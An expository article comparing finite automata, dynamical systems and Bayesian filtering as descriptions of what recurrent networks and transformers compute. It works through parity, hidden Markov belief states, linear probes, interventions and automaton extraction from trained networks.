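# Which model of computation describes what neural networks do: finite automata, dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering

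## What does it mean to give a model of computation for a neural network?

A model of computation is a simplified description of a machine that processes information. It specifies the states the machine can be in, how each input changes the state, and what output follows. A state is whatever the machine keeps from past inputs that affects its later outputs. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through many steps of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly correcting the network on examples, so no programmer chooses the method the network uses. People can inspect the weights but learn little from reading them, which is why researchers look for a simpler machine that does the same job in the same way.

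Researchers have proposed four main kinds of machine as models of networks that process sequences, such as the language models behind chatbots. A finite automaton moves between a finite set of states. A second kind, also from automata theory, adds memory such as a counter or a stack. A dynamical system has a set of possible states, often a continuous space, and a rule for how the state changes over time. A Bayesian filter assigns probabilities to the possible states of something that can't be observed directly and updates them as evidence arrives.

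In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nets of idealised neurons, each either firing or silent. Forcada (2002), in *Neural Networks*, reports that these nets were the first model of a finite automaton, and that Marvin Minsky later showed that such nets can simulate any finite automaton. The correspondence is exact because the neurons are binary. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) explains that a net of N on-off units with feedback has at most 2ᴺ states. Modern networks compute with continuous quantities, and the right description of them is an open question.

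### Recurrent networks and transformers

Both main types of network read a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in the simplest experiments, single bits. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers called a vector.

A recurrent network keeps one state vector and updates it at every token. If xₜ is the token at step t and hₜ is the state after it, then hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where f is the same at every step. The network computes its output from hₜ. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, built an influential version in which "context units" hold a copy of the previous internal activity and feed it back in with the next input. Everything a recurrent network retains of the past has to fit into hₜ, which stays the same size however long the input is.

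A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a separate vector for every token, and all earlier tokens stay readable. It passes these vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention scores the earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and brings in a weighted average of information from those positions. A small feedforward network then transforms each position on its own. Neither operation overwrites the existing vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the vector after a layer as the vector before it, plus the attention output, plus the feedforward output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that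 every layer reads from and adds to.

Recurrent networks and transformers keep their state in different places. At token 10,000, a recurrent network has applied its update 10,000 times, each time to the previous result. A transformer with 30 layers has applied only those 30 layers in succession, however long the text. Its state, in the sense defined above, is all the vectors it holds for earlier tokens, and their number grows with the sequence. It has no single vector that returns to an earlier value the way an automaton returns to an earlier state. This is why van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, consider the automaton a less natural description of transformers than of recurrent networks.

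Language models of both types usually learn by next-token prediction. Given the start of a sequence, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. This procedure doesn't specify any states, counters or beliefs, so if a trained network contains any of these, they arose because they helped it predict.

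### Four machines for one small task

Consider the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, which computer scientists call parity. A finite automaton solves it with two states, Even and Odd, starting in Even:

| Current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

On the string 1101, the machine moves to Odd, returns to Even, stays in Even, and ends in Odd, which is correct because the string has three ones. The same two rows work for strings of any length. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network on all strings of up to 10 bits, and it also answered correctly on strings of up to 10,000 bits. An automaton would produce that result, but a memorised list of the training strings could not.

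The two-state machine belongs to a family that automata theory orders by memory. Parity needs only two states. A machine that counted the ones would also work, but it would store a growing number when only its last binary digit matters. Deciding whether a string has as many ones as zeros takes more memory. After a run of ones, the machine must store how many zeros would cancel them, and since the run can be any length, no fixed number of states is enough. A counter that goes up for each one and down for each zero solves the problem.

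| Machine | Memory in addition to a finite set of states | Example task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite automaton | None | Is the number of ones odd? |
| Counter machine | One or more whole numbers to raise, lower and compare with zero | Are there as many ones as zeros? |
| Stack machine | A pile of symbols, with only the top one readable | Output the string backwards |
| Bounded-tape machine | A tape of limited length, readable and writable anywhere | Output the string twice |
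| Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Any computation an algorithm can carry out |

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) used this ordering to classify networks. The linguist Noam Chomsky's hierarchy sorts problems by the weakest machine that can solve them, and "regular" problems are those a finite automaton can solve. Counters do not fit the order perfectly, because one counter amounts to a stack with a single kind of symbol, but several counters can do some things that one stack cannot.

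The dynamical description of parity uses a single continuous number, h, which starts at +1. Each 1 in the input multiplies h by −1 and each 0 leaves it unchanged, so the sign of h gives the answer. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) uses a similar one-number state to show how little memory parity requires. The automaton's two states correspond to two regions of the number line, positive and negative, and each 1 moves h from one region to the other. *Finite-state computation in analog neural networks* (Forcada and Carrasco, 2001) gives general conditions for a continuous network to behave as a given automaton. Each automaton state needs its own region, and the regions must not overlap. The network must start in the correct region, every input must move every point in a region into the region for the automaton's next state, and the network's outputs must match the automaton's.

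The continuous description adds an account of errors. Suppose a small disturbance moves h from 1 to 0.8. Flipping the sign doesn't change the size of the error, so the error persists, and later disturbances add to it. Suppose instead that each step also passes the state through a squashing function, so that a 0 turns h into tanh(2h) and a 1 turns it into −tanh(2h). Under a run of zeros, this rule has fixed points, values it leaves unchanged, near +0.96 and −0.96. A state at 0.80 moves to 0.92, then 0.95, then 0.96. Both points are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them, so the machine corrects small errors.

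Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that recurrent networks lack this repair if they preserve the states exactly and their update only multiplies the state by factors that do not depend on it and adds to it. In their experiments, a recurrent tanh network trained on strings of up to 60 tokens still tracked parity at 1,000 tokens, the longest length tested. Several networks without repair did too, which shows that uncorrected errors can stay small for a long time.

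Bayesian filtering becomes useful when the machine's input is unreliable. Suppose the true bits are fair coin tosses and a noisy channel flips each one with probability 0.1 before the machine reads it. The true parity is then hidden, which makes this a simple case of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits visible symbols. The filter's state, called a belief state, is the probability distribution over the hidden states given the symbols so far. Bayes' rule updates it at each symbol. As the machine reads 1101, the probability that the true number of ones is odd goes from 0 to 0.90, then 0.18, 0.24 and 0.70.

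The two-state automaton, run on the bits as received, would output "odd", which is also the filter's best guess. The two always agree in this example, but the filter also gives a level of confidence, which decays as more bits arrive. After 20 bits, the probability is within one percentage point of a half, whatever the bits were. A two-state automaton cannot represent that decay. Without noise, the probabilities would always be 0 or 1, and the filter would behave exactly like the automaton.

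### What a network could compute, what it learns, and what describes it

Papers about "what neural networks compute" often mix three questions. One is about capacity, or whether any weights would make this kind of network perform the task. Recurrent networks can clearly compute parity, since they only need to keep track of one number. The question took longer to settle for transformers. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proved that the minimum is two layers.

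Even if suitable weights exist for a task, training may not find them. Forcada warned that researchers sometimes blame a network's design for a failure that may come from the training method. Delétang and colleagues trained small networks to compute parity on strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 bits. The best recurrent network scored 100% and the best transformer 52%, while guessing would score 50%. The transformer's score doesn't show whether weights that compute parity exist, and the researchers caution that their training may have missed them.

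A network can also train successfully and still use a method other than the obvious one. Elman gave a small recurrent network a stream of 3,000 bits in which two random bits were always followed by a third that was 1 if the two differed and 0 if they matched. After 600 passes, the network's average error fell at every third bit, the only predictable one. Its individual outputs showed that it applied the same-or-different rule at every position, including those where the next bit was random, although the average error alone would suggest that it had learned the pattern of threes. An ideal predictor would keep track of its place in the pattern and give even odds at the other two positions.

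The remaining question is which description best explains and predicts the network that training produced. A description can be true without helping with either. By the counting argument above, a recurrent network with 100 units, each stored as a 32-bit number, is a finite automaton with up to 2³²⁰⁰ states, which is too many to tell us anything useful about the network. The automaton description is informative when a few states are enough to capture the network's behavior.

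Even then, more than one machine can describe the same behaviour. In a recurrent network trained on parity, Delétang and colleagues found four clusters of internal states, one for each combination of the running answer and the last bit read. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton with far more than two states from their network, then reduced it to the two-state machine by merging redundant states. All of these machines give the same answers. The two-state machine summarises the behaviour best, but the larger ones better describe the network's internal states.

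Bayesian descriptions depend even more on the observer's choices. To interpret a system as a filter, an observer assigns a probability distribution to each of its internal states and checks that the states change as Bayes' rule requires. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) concludes that the resulting model is as much a property of the observer as of the system.

### Probes and interventions

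Outputs alone often cannot distinguish these descriptions, so researchers look at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it runs. They usually start with the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. A linear probe is a linear map fitted to read a chosen quantity from the activations. For parity, a researcher would record the state vector h after many strings, label each "even" or "odd", and look for weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b positive for the odd strings and negative for the even ones. The researcher would then check whether the same w and b work on new strings. Researchers keep the probe linear because a powerful probe could compute parity itself. A linear map applied directly to the bits of a long random string does little better than guessing, so a high score suggests that the network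 has computed parity. To look for a Bayesian filter, the researcher fits the map to the filter's probabilities instead of the labels.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021) discusses this limitation in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher can intervene on an activation and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In the parity case, one could run a recurrent network on 110 and on 100, then replace the state after 110 with the state after 100. If the network works like the two-state automaton, its answer should switch from even to odd, and its answers after any further bits should also be the opposite of those in the original run.

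Probes and interventions can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the final count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layers, a probe read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but changing these activations had no effect on the answer.

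Barez and colleagues point out that interventions can also mislead, because an artificial change may alter several features at once or produce the expected output by a route the network does not normally use. Correctly predicting the effect of one edit is therefore modest evidence for a hypothesis, and the evidence is stronger when the hypothesis also predicts what happens afterwards. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) ran such a test in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, using networks trained with a little noise in the activations. The internal states formed separate clusters, and when the researchers randomly perturbed a state away from its cluster, the network's later states converged back to the original clusters.

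## Are the candidates rivals, and where do their predictions differ?

In the parity example, removing the noise turned the Bayesian filter into the two-state automaton. The same overlap exists for any hidden Markov model (HMM), because the rule an ideal observer uses to update its beliefs also defines a dynamical system and is an automaton's transition rule. So evidence that a network does Bayesian filtering doesn't by itself count against the other two descriptions. The three compete only where they predict different activations or different responses to an intervention.

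### One formula, read in three ways

Suppose an observer knows the rules of an HMM but sees only its tokens. The belief state η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. When token x arrives, the observer computes a new belief η′:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

Each possible token x has its own square matrix, T(x). The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the HMM, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying η by T(x) gives, for each state j, the probability that the next token is x and that the HMM ends up in j. Multiplying the result by **1**, a column of ones, adds up these entries. The sum is the probability that the observer gave to x before seeing it, and dividing by it makes the new belief add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, which divides the joint probability of state and evidence by the probability of the evidence. Shai, Marzen and colleagues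 (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used this formula to predict what a transformer should hold in its activations.

The same formula defines a dynamical system. With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token has a fixed function that maps the current point to the next one. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, identify this as an iterated function system, a set of functions applied one after another at random. The probability of applying the function for x is ηT(x)**1**, which depends on the current point.

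The formula also defines an automaton, because the current belief and the next token determine the next belief. The beliefs are the states and the tokens label the transitions. Researchers call this automaton, together with its transition probabilities, the mixed-state presentation ("mixed state" is another name for a belief). Jurgens and Crutchfield build it by starting a list with the HMM's long-run distribution over its states, computing the next belief for each possible token, adding any new beliefs to the list, and repeating the process for those. If the list stops growing, the filter is a finite automaton.

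### A filter with seven states

The list is short for the Zero-One-Random process, which Shai and colleagues use as their introductory example. The source repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. It has three hidden states: S₀ emits 0 and leads to S₁, S₁ emits 1 and leads to S_R, and S_R emits either bit with probability ½ and leads back to S₀.

An observer who arrives at an unknown moment gives each state probability ⅓. Suppose the first token is a 0. It came either from S₀ (probability ⅓), in which case the source is now in S₁, or from S_R (probability ⅓ × ½ = ⅙), in which case it is now in S₀. The numerator of the formula is therefore (⅙, ⅓, 0), its entries add up to ½, and the new belief is (⅓, ⅔, 0). Continuing by hand produces seven beliefs and no more:

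| Shortest history | Belief in (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 | After a 0, go to | After a 1, go to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | (⅓, ⅔, 0) | ⅔ | ⅔ | 00 | 01 |
| 1 | (⅓, 0, ⅔) | ⅓ | ⅓ | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | (½, ½, 0) | ½ | ¾ | 00 | 01 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 00 | impossible |
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | ½ | impossible | 01 |
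| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | ½ | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The first four beliefs are transient, which means the observer leaves them and never returns. The other three are recurrent. After at most three tokens, the observer knows the source's state, and from then on its belief cycles through the three corners in step with the source.

Three of the seven beliefs give the next token even odds of being 0 or 1, but they give different probabilities that the token after it is a 1: ½ for the uniform start, ¾ for the belief after "10" and 0 for the belief after "01". A machine that stored only its next-token probabilities would merge the three and then predict the later token badly. Training on next-token prediction therefore rewards a network for keeping distinctions that don't affect its immediate output. This argument is strict for a recurrent network, which cannot recover anything missing from its state vector.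 Shai and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less direct for a transformer, which can reread earlier tokens.

### A filter with infinitely many states

The Mess3 process also has three hidden states, and it emits the tokens A, B and C. Shai and colleagues print its matrices. The one for A is:

| Current state | Emit A, go to 1 | Emit A, go to 2 | Emit A, go to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
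| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

These numbers and the matrices for B and C describe a simple rule. At each step, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's token (A for state 1, B for 2, C for 3) with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

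Starting from a uniform belief, the update for token A multiplies each column total of the table by ⅓. The column totals are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, so after division the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is also A, the numerator is about (0.6566, 0.0085, 0.0085) and the belief becomes (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), up to rounding. If the next token is B, the numerator is about (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085) and the belief becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Reading B first and then A would give (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), so the belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as how many of each there are.

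This list never ends, because each further A in an unbroken run of As produces a new belief. The probability of state 1 goes from 0.333 to 0.850, 0.975, 0.988 and 0.989, and it approaches a fixed point near 0.9893 without reaching it. No finite automaton can therefore reproduce the filter exactly. Mixed sequences scatter the beliefs across the triangle in a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole. The function for A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, skewed triangle near corner 1, and the functions for B and C do the same at their corners. Applying the functions again puts smaller copies inside each copy. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) also describes this fractal structure.

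Jurgens and Crutchfield explain why the beliefs settle onto such a shape. They measure the distance between two beliefs by the largest difference in the log odds of any pair of states. By this measure, a matrix with only positive entries brings every pair of beliefs closer together. For the Mess3 matrices, their formula gives a factor of at most 17/19, so each token shrinks the distance by at least a tenth. Two observers who start with different beliefs and read the same tokens therefore come to agree. But in parity without noise, two observers who start with opposite answers both flip them at every 1, so they never agree.

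The two sources differ in a property called unifilarity. A source is unifilar if its current state and the token it emits determine its next state. Zero-One-Random is unifilar, so an observer who has once identified its state never loses track of it. Mess3 can emit an A from state 1 and end up in any of the three states, so the observer's uncertainty returns at every step. Jurgens and Crutchfield note that sources without this property typically produce infinitely many beliefs. One exception is a two-state source whose output and next state are chosen by separate fair coin tosses. It is not unifilar, but the observer's belief stays at ½ for each state throughout.

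An infinite set of beliefs need not be a fractal. Jurgens and Crutchfield also analyse a two-state source with the tokens △ and □. In state 1 it always emits △, then stays or moves to state 2 with equal chance. In state 2 it either emits △ and stays, or emits □ and returns to state 1, again with equal chance. A □ therefore shows that the source is now in state 1. After n triangles in a row since the last □, the formula gives state 1 the probability 1/(n + 1): ½, then ⅓, then ¼. Each belief corresponds to a different number of triangles, so the filter is also a counter. By contrast, *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) contains a two-state source whose beliefs form a Cantor set, the fractal left after repeatedly cutting the middle out of every segment of a line.

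Shai and colleagues point out that a source of correctly matched brackets, which one would normally build with a stack, is equivalent to an HMM with an infinite chain of hidden states. An HMM with unlimited states can generate any process that the machines in the automata hierarchy can, so those machines differ from HMMs in how compactly they describe a process.

### States defined by their futures

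Many different HMMs generate the same sequences, and a belief over hidden states depends on which HMM the observer assumes. Splitting S₀ into two copies that behave identically adds a fourth number to the belief without changing any prediction. In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young removed this dependence by defining states from the sequences alone. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if every possible future is as likely after one as after the other. The ε-machine of a process consists of its causal states and the token-labelled transitions between them. It is the smallest optimal predictor that works by moving between states in this way.

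In *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, Crutchfield (2017) recalls looking for a way to classify chaotic continuous systems as automata theory classifies machines with stacks, queues and counters. The theory of belief geometry thus grew out of an attempt to connect automata with dynamical systems. It allows infinitely many states. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) allow the causal states of a process to form a finite set, an infinite list, a continuum or a Cantor set.

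For Zero-One-Random, the ε-machine has three recurrent causal states, which match the states of the source. The four transient beliefs are also causal states if the definition includes short pasts, and *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) interprets such states as the computational effort of synchronising with the process. For Mess3, different beliefs imply different futures, so every belief is a separate causal state. Three states are enough to generate the process, but predicting it perfectly takes infinitely many, which a network with limited precision can't hold. One compromise is to divide the space of beliefs into small cells and treat each cell as one state. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) bounds how fast the number of cells must grow as the predictions improve. A finite automaton can therefore approximate the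 Mess3 filter as closely as one likes, but it needs more states as the approximation improves.

*Predictive State Representations* (2004) describes a system's state as a set of predictions about tests, meaning outcomes that one could observe next, and does not use hidden states. For Zero-One-Random, two tests are enough: whether the next two tokens are 00 and whether they are 11. The pair 00 can only begin in S_R and 11 only in S₁, and each occurs half the time from that state. Doubling the two predictions therefore gives the probabilities of S_R and S₁, and S₀ has the rest. The predictions and the belief over hidden states are thus linear functions of each other.

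A weighted automaton is more general still. It starts with a vector, multiplies it by one matrix for each symbol it reads, and turns the result into a single number with a fixed linear function. An ordinary finite automaton is the special case in which the vector has a 1 at the current state and 0 elsewhere, and the matrices only move the 1. In the automaton for parity, reading a 1 swaps the vector's two entries. A weighted automaton can also count. If its vector starts as (1, 0), and each 1 in the input adds the first entry to the second while each 0 subtracts it, the second entry is the number of ones minus the number of zeros. Unlike a counter machine, a weighted automaton has no comparison operation to check whether this entry is zero.

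Applied to an HMM, the weighted automaton computes the belief update without the division and outputs the probability of the whole sequence. The same arithmetic works when the entries are not probabilities. A generalised HMM, as Riechers and colleagues define it, keeps the update formula but allows negative entries in the matrices and the state vector, as long as the probabilities computed for whole sequences are never negative and add up to one. It replaces the column of ones with a column vector that the sum of the matrices leaves unchanged.

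Some of these formalisms are special cases of others. Every HMM is a generalised HMM whose entries are all non-negative. Thon and Jaeger (2015), in *Links Between Multiplicity Automata, Observable Operator Models and Predictive State Representations*, show that weighted automata contain all of these models, and that full predictive state representations add inputs, such as an agent's actions, to the process. Srinivasan, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum Tensor Networks, Stochastic Processes, and Weighted Automata*, treat predictive state representations without such inputs as equivalent to weighted automata that compute probabilities, provided that the sequences never end.

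Allowing negative entries lets finite models generate some processes that no finite HMM can. Srinivasan and colleagues cite one that has a finite predictive state representation. Riechers and colleagues report two strict inclusions: finite quantum systems generate some processes that no finite HMM can, and finite generalised HMMs generate some that no finite quantum system can. Srinivasan and colleagues had left the second open. But when negative entries are allowed, no algorithm can decide, for every set of matrices, whether some long sequence will receive a negative probability.

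A neural network's activations are real numbers of either sign, so training need not keep the network's state inside a triangle of probabilities. An HMM needs infinitely many hidden states to generate one of the processes that Riechers and colleagues study, but a generalised HMM can represent it with states that lie in a flat disc. If a network trained on this process arranges its activations in a disc, a probe that tests only for the beliefs of a finite HMM will miss the disc.

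### What to look for inside a network

| Description | Expected arrangement of activations | Expected effect of a new token | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite automaton | A few tight clusters, each standing for a state | A sharp transition that sends the whole cluster into one next cluster | Differences within a cluster change later outputs |
| Counter or stack machine | A variable that tracks the count or the stored symbols | The count changes by a fixed step, or the top symbol comes or goes | The variable stops tracking beyond a certain depth |
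| Continuous dynamical system | Points near a low-dimensional surface with fixed points | The point follows a smooth flow that nearby points share | The flow fails to predict the response to small disturbances |
| Bayesian filter | A continuous set of points that one linear map carries onto the belief geometry | The point moves as the update formula prescribes | Pasts with different futures share the same activations |

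The finite-automaton and dynamical-systems descriptions are compatible whenever the clusters sit at attractors, as in the tanh version of parity, so finding fixed points inside clusters supports both. Because every recurrent network is literally a dynamical system, the dynamical-systems description is useful only if a few dimensions and fixed points explain what the network does.

Clusters and continuous beliefs are easier to tell apart, but only on a suitable task. On Zero-One-Random the ideal filter has seven states, so both descriptions predict tight clusters. A successful linear probe adds little there, because a linear map with an added constant can send seven points in general position to any seven targets, including wrong ones. Seven points will usually be in general position in 64 dimensions, the width of the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained. Mess3 is a much harder test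 because one map has to place every sequence correctly, and there are 59,049 sequences of ten tokens alone. An automaton with few states would leave visible gaps in the fractal. In a related comparison by Riechers and colleagues, the activations of networks trained on Mess3 matched the similarities between exact beliefs almost perfectly (R² of 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit). The activations were a worse match for the similarities from a model that remembers three tokens (0.50 to 0.88).

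An intervention can distinguish the two descriptions even on Zero-One-Random. It sets a recurrent network's state to the midpoint between its state after "11", when the source is certainly in S₀, and its state after "00", when the source is certainly in S₁. Riechers and colleagues show that mixing two predictive vectors mixes their predicted futures in the same proportions. A network that uses a linear belief code should therefore make the same predictions as it would after the history "10". It should give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next token and, if that token is 0, predict that a 1 will follow. A network with sharp boundaries between its states should behave as if it were in S₀ or S₁ and predict the next token with near certainty. A seven-state automaton could have a separate cluster for "10", but the automaton description doesn't imply that this cluster lies at the midpoint.

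A counter and a belief also differ on the source with triangles and squares. A counter changes by the same amount with each triangle, so its values after runs of 9 and 99 triangles are far apart. The beliefs after those runs are 0.1 and 0.01, which are close together, as are the ideal probabilities that the next token is a □, 0.45 and 0.495. A probe fitted on short runs and tested on long ones would show which scale the network's activations follow. The network might represent both, in which case only intervening on each would show which one it uses.

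Such tests can't distinguish some of the candidates. Predictive states and beliefs over a minimal HMM are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe that finds one also finds the other, and the result can't show whether the network represents hidden causes or only a set of forecasts. Another close competitor is a finite-window predictor, which uses only a fixed number of the most recent tokens. On Mess3, older tokens quickly lose their influence. After a long run of Cs, a single A raises the probability of state 1 to 0.40, a second raises it to 0.88 and a third to 0.98, while an endless run of As would give 0.99. A network that used only the last four or five tokens would therefore come close to the ideal filter on most sequences, and the experimenter would have to seek out the sequences on which the two still differ.

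## Do recurrent networks learn finite automata?

Automata theory grew partly out of the study of neural nets. In 1956, Stephen Kleene worked out which sets of input sequences can bring a McCulloch-Pitts net into a given state. He called these sets regular events. Forcada and Carrasco point out that they are the regular languages that computer scientists now define with finite automata. Minsky later proved that such nets can simulate any finite automaton, and he gave an explicit construction in which the number of neurons is proportional to the number of states.

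Binary neurons are hard to train because the standard method, gradient descent, measures how the error responds to a slight change in each weight, and a slight change usually has no effect on a neuron that is either on or off. Researchers therefore turned to neurons with continuous outputs. A network of these neurons has no built-in tendency towards a few discrete states, so researchers had to test experimentally whether training produces such states.

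In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) ran one of the first such experiments. They trained an Elman network to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar, an automaton that emits a letter at each transition. Each letter appeared at two places in the grammar, so the current letter alone did not determine what could follow. The network's state vector had only three numbers. After 60,000 training strings, the researchers tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% obeyed the grammar. They counted a string as accepted if the network predicted each letter as a possible successor. By that measure, it accepted every grammatical string and rejected all the others. It also made no mistakes on strings of more than 100 letters, although no training string had more than 30.

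The state vectors formed one cluster for each node of the grammar. Within each cluster, they were also grouped by the route taken to the node, which an ordinary automaton does not record. When the researchers gave a network more units than it needed, it could pass the same tests without forming clusters that matched the nodes. The title of the same researchers' longer study, *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991), describes such networks well.

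Cleeremans and colleagues also found a case where the network lost a state it needed. They used a grammar in which the last letter depended on the first and the letters in between carried no information about either. After 2.4 million letters of training, the network still predicted both possible last letters, whatever the first letter was. When the probabilities of the middle letters depended slightly on the first letter, the network predicted the last letter correctly in 66.9% of trials.

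Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed that trained networks often get worse as strings get longer because their internal states drift. They showed how to avoid this by setting the weights by hand. Their construction has one neuron per automaton state, plus one for the output, and every programmed weight is +H or −H. Ignoring small contributions from other neurons, a neuron that should keep its value x updates it to 1/(1 + e^(−H(x − ½))). If H is 4 or less, every starting value moves to ½ and the memory is lost. Above 4, there are two attractors, one near 0 and one near 1, so the memory lasts. Omlin and Giles encoded a random 100-state automaton and ran the network on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. It made no errors once H exceeded 6.3.

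So suitable weights exist, but Forcada and Carrasco suggest why they may be hard to find by training. Large weights push the neurons onto the flat ends of their response curves, where changing the weights hardly affects the error, so gradient descent barely adjusts them.

### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers try to extract an automaton from it. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, trace the method to work by Lee Giles and colleagues in 1991 and 1992. The researcher divides the space of state vectors into cells and treats each cell as one state of the automaton. A program starts from the network's initial vector, feeds in each possible symbol, and records which cell the new vector falls into. It repeats this from the first vector to land in each new cell, until no new cells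 appear. A standard algorithm then merges states that produce the same output for every continuation.

The extracted automaton depends on how the researcher divides the network's states into cells. In the tanh machine for parity from the first section, the state starts at 1 and changes sign whenever the machine reads a 1. If the researcher cuts the number line at 0, the procedure gives the correct two-state automaton. If the cut is at 0.96 instead, the first 1 takes the state to −0.964, in the lower cell, and a second 1 takes it to 0.959, which is still just below the cut. The extracted automaton can never leave the lower cell, so it classifies the string 11 as odd, while the network correctly classifies it as even.

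Omlin and Giles divided each dimension into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per dimension, a network with 50 units has 2⁵⁰ cells. Other researchers used k-means, an algorithm that sorts observed vectors into a chosen number of clusters. Both methods fix the cells in advance and cannot detect when a cell is too coarse.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) solved this problem with L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an unknown automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string, and running the network on the string gives the answer. L\* assigns two strings to the same state until it finds an ending that, when added to both, produces one string that is accepted and one that is rejected. It then proposes the smallest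 automaton that fits all the answers so far. An equivalence query asks whether this automaton is correct and, if not, for a string on which it fails.

Nobody can check a network on every string, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the equivalence query. They divide the network's state space into cells, starting with one cell that covers the whole space, and compare the rough automaton these cells form with the one L\* proposes. Suppose L\* has proposed the two-state parity machine. The empty string and the string 1 lead to different states of the proposal but fall into the same cell, so the two automata conflict. The program then runs the network on both strings. If the network classifies the empty string as even and 1 as odd, as the proposal does, the cell is too coarse and the program splits it. If the network's output for either string differs from the proposal's, the program returns that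 string to L\* as a counterexample. Every state in the final automaton therefore reflects a difference in the network's outputs, but the automaton is not guaranteed to match the network on all strings.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars, a common benchmark of seven small languages. It extracted the correct automaton from each of the seven networks in under two seconds. On networks trained on random 10-state automata, it found small and accurate automata within 30 seconds. The equal-interval method did not finish on the same networks in 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

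The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognise email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extraction never settled on a small automaton. The last one it completed had 134 states and did little better than guessing on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned. Another network had learned to recognise correctly matched brackets, which no finite automaton can do at every depth. With each counterexample, L\* produced an automaton that handled one more level of nesting. In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues note that some recurrent networks can count, and that a finite automaton may not be enough to describe those networks.

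Forcada and Carrasco report that extracted automata often classify long strings correctly where the original network fails. Such an automaton describes the task exactly but the network's behavior only approximately, which is one reason critics have objected that extraction may create the automaton rather than find it in the network.

Later methods handle a wider range of networks and inputs. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L\* to language models, which output probabilities. It extracts an automaton with probabilities on its transitions and tolerates small differences when comparing the network's predictions. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends extraction to real-number inputs by labelling each transition with an interval. The user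 must choose the basic ranges in advance. On versions of the Tomita grammars in which positive and negative numbers replace the two symbols, the extracted automata had one to four states and agreed fully with the networks in testing.

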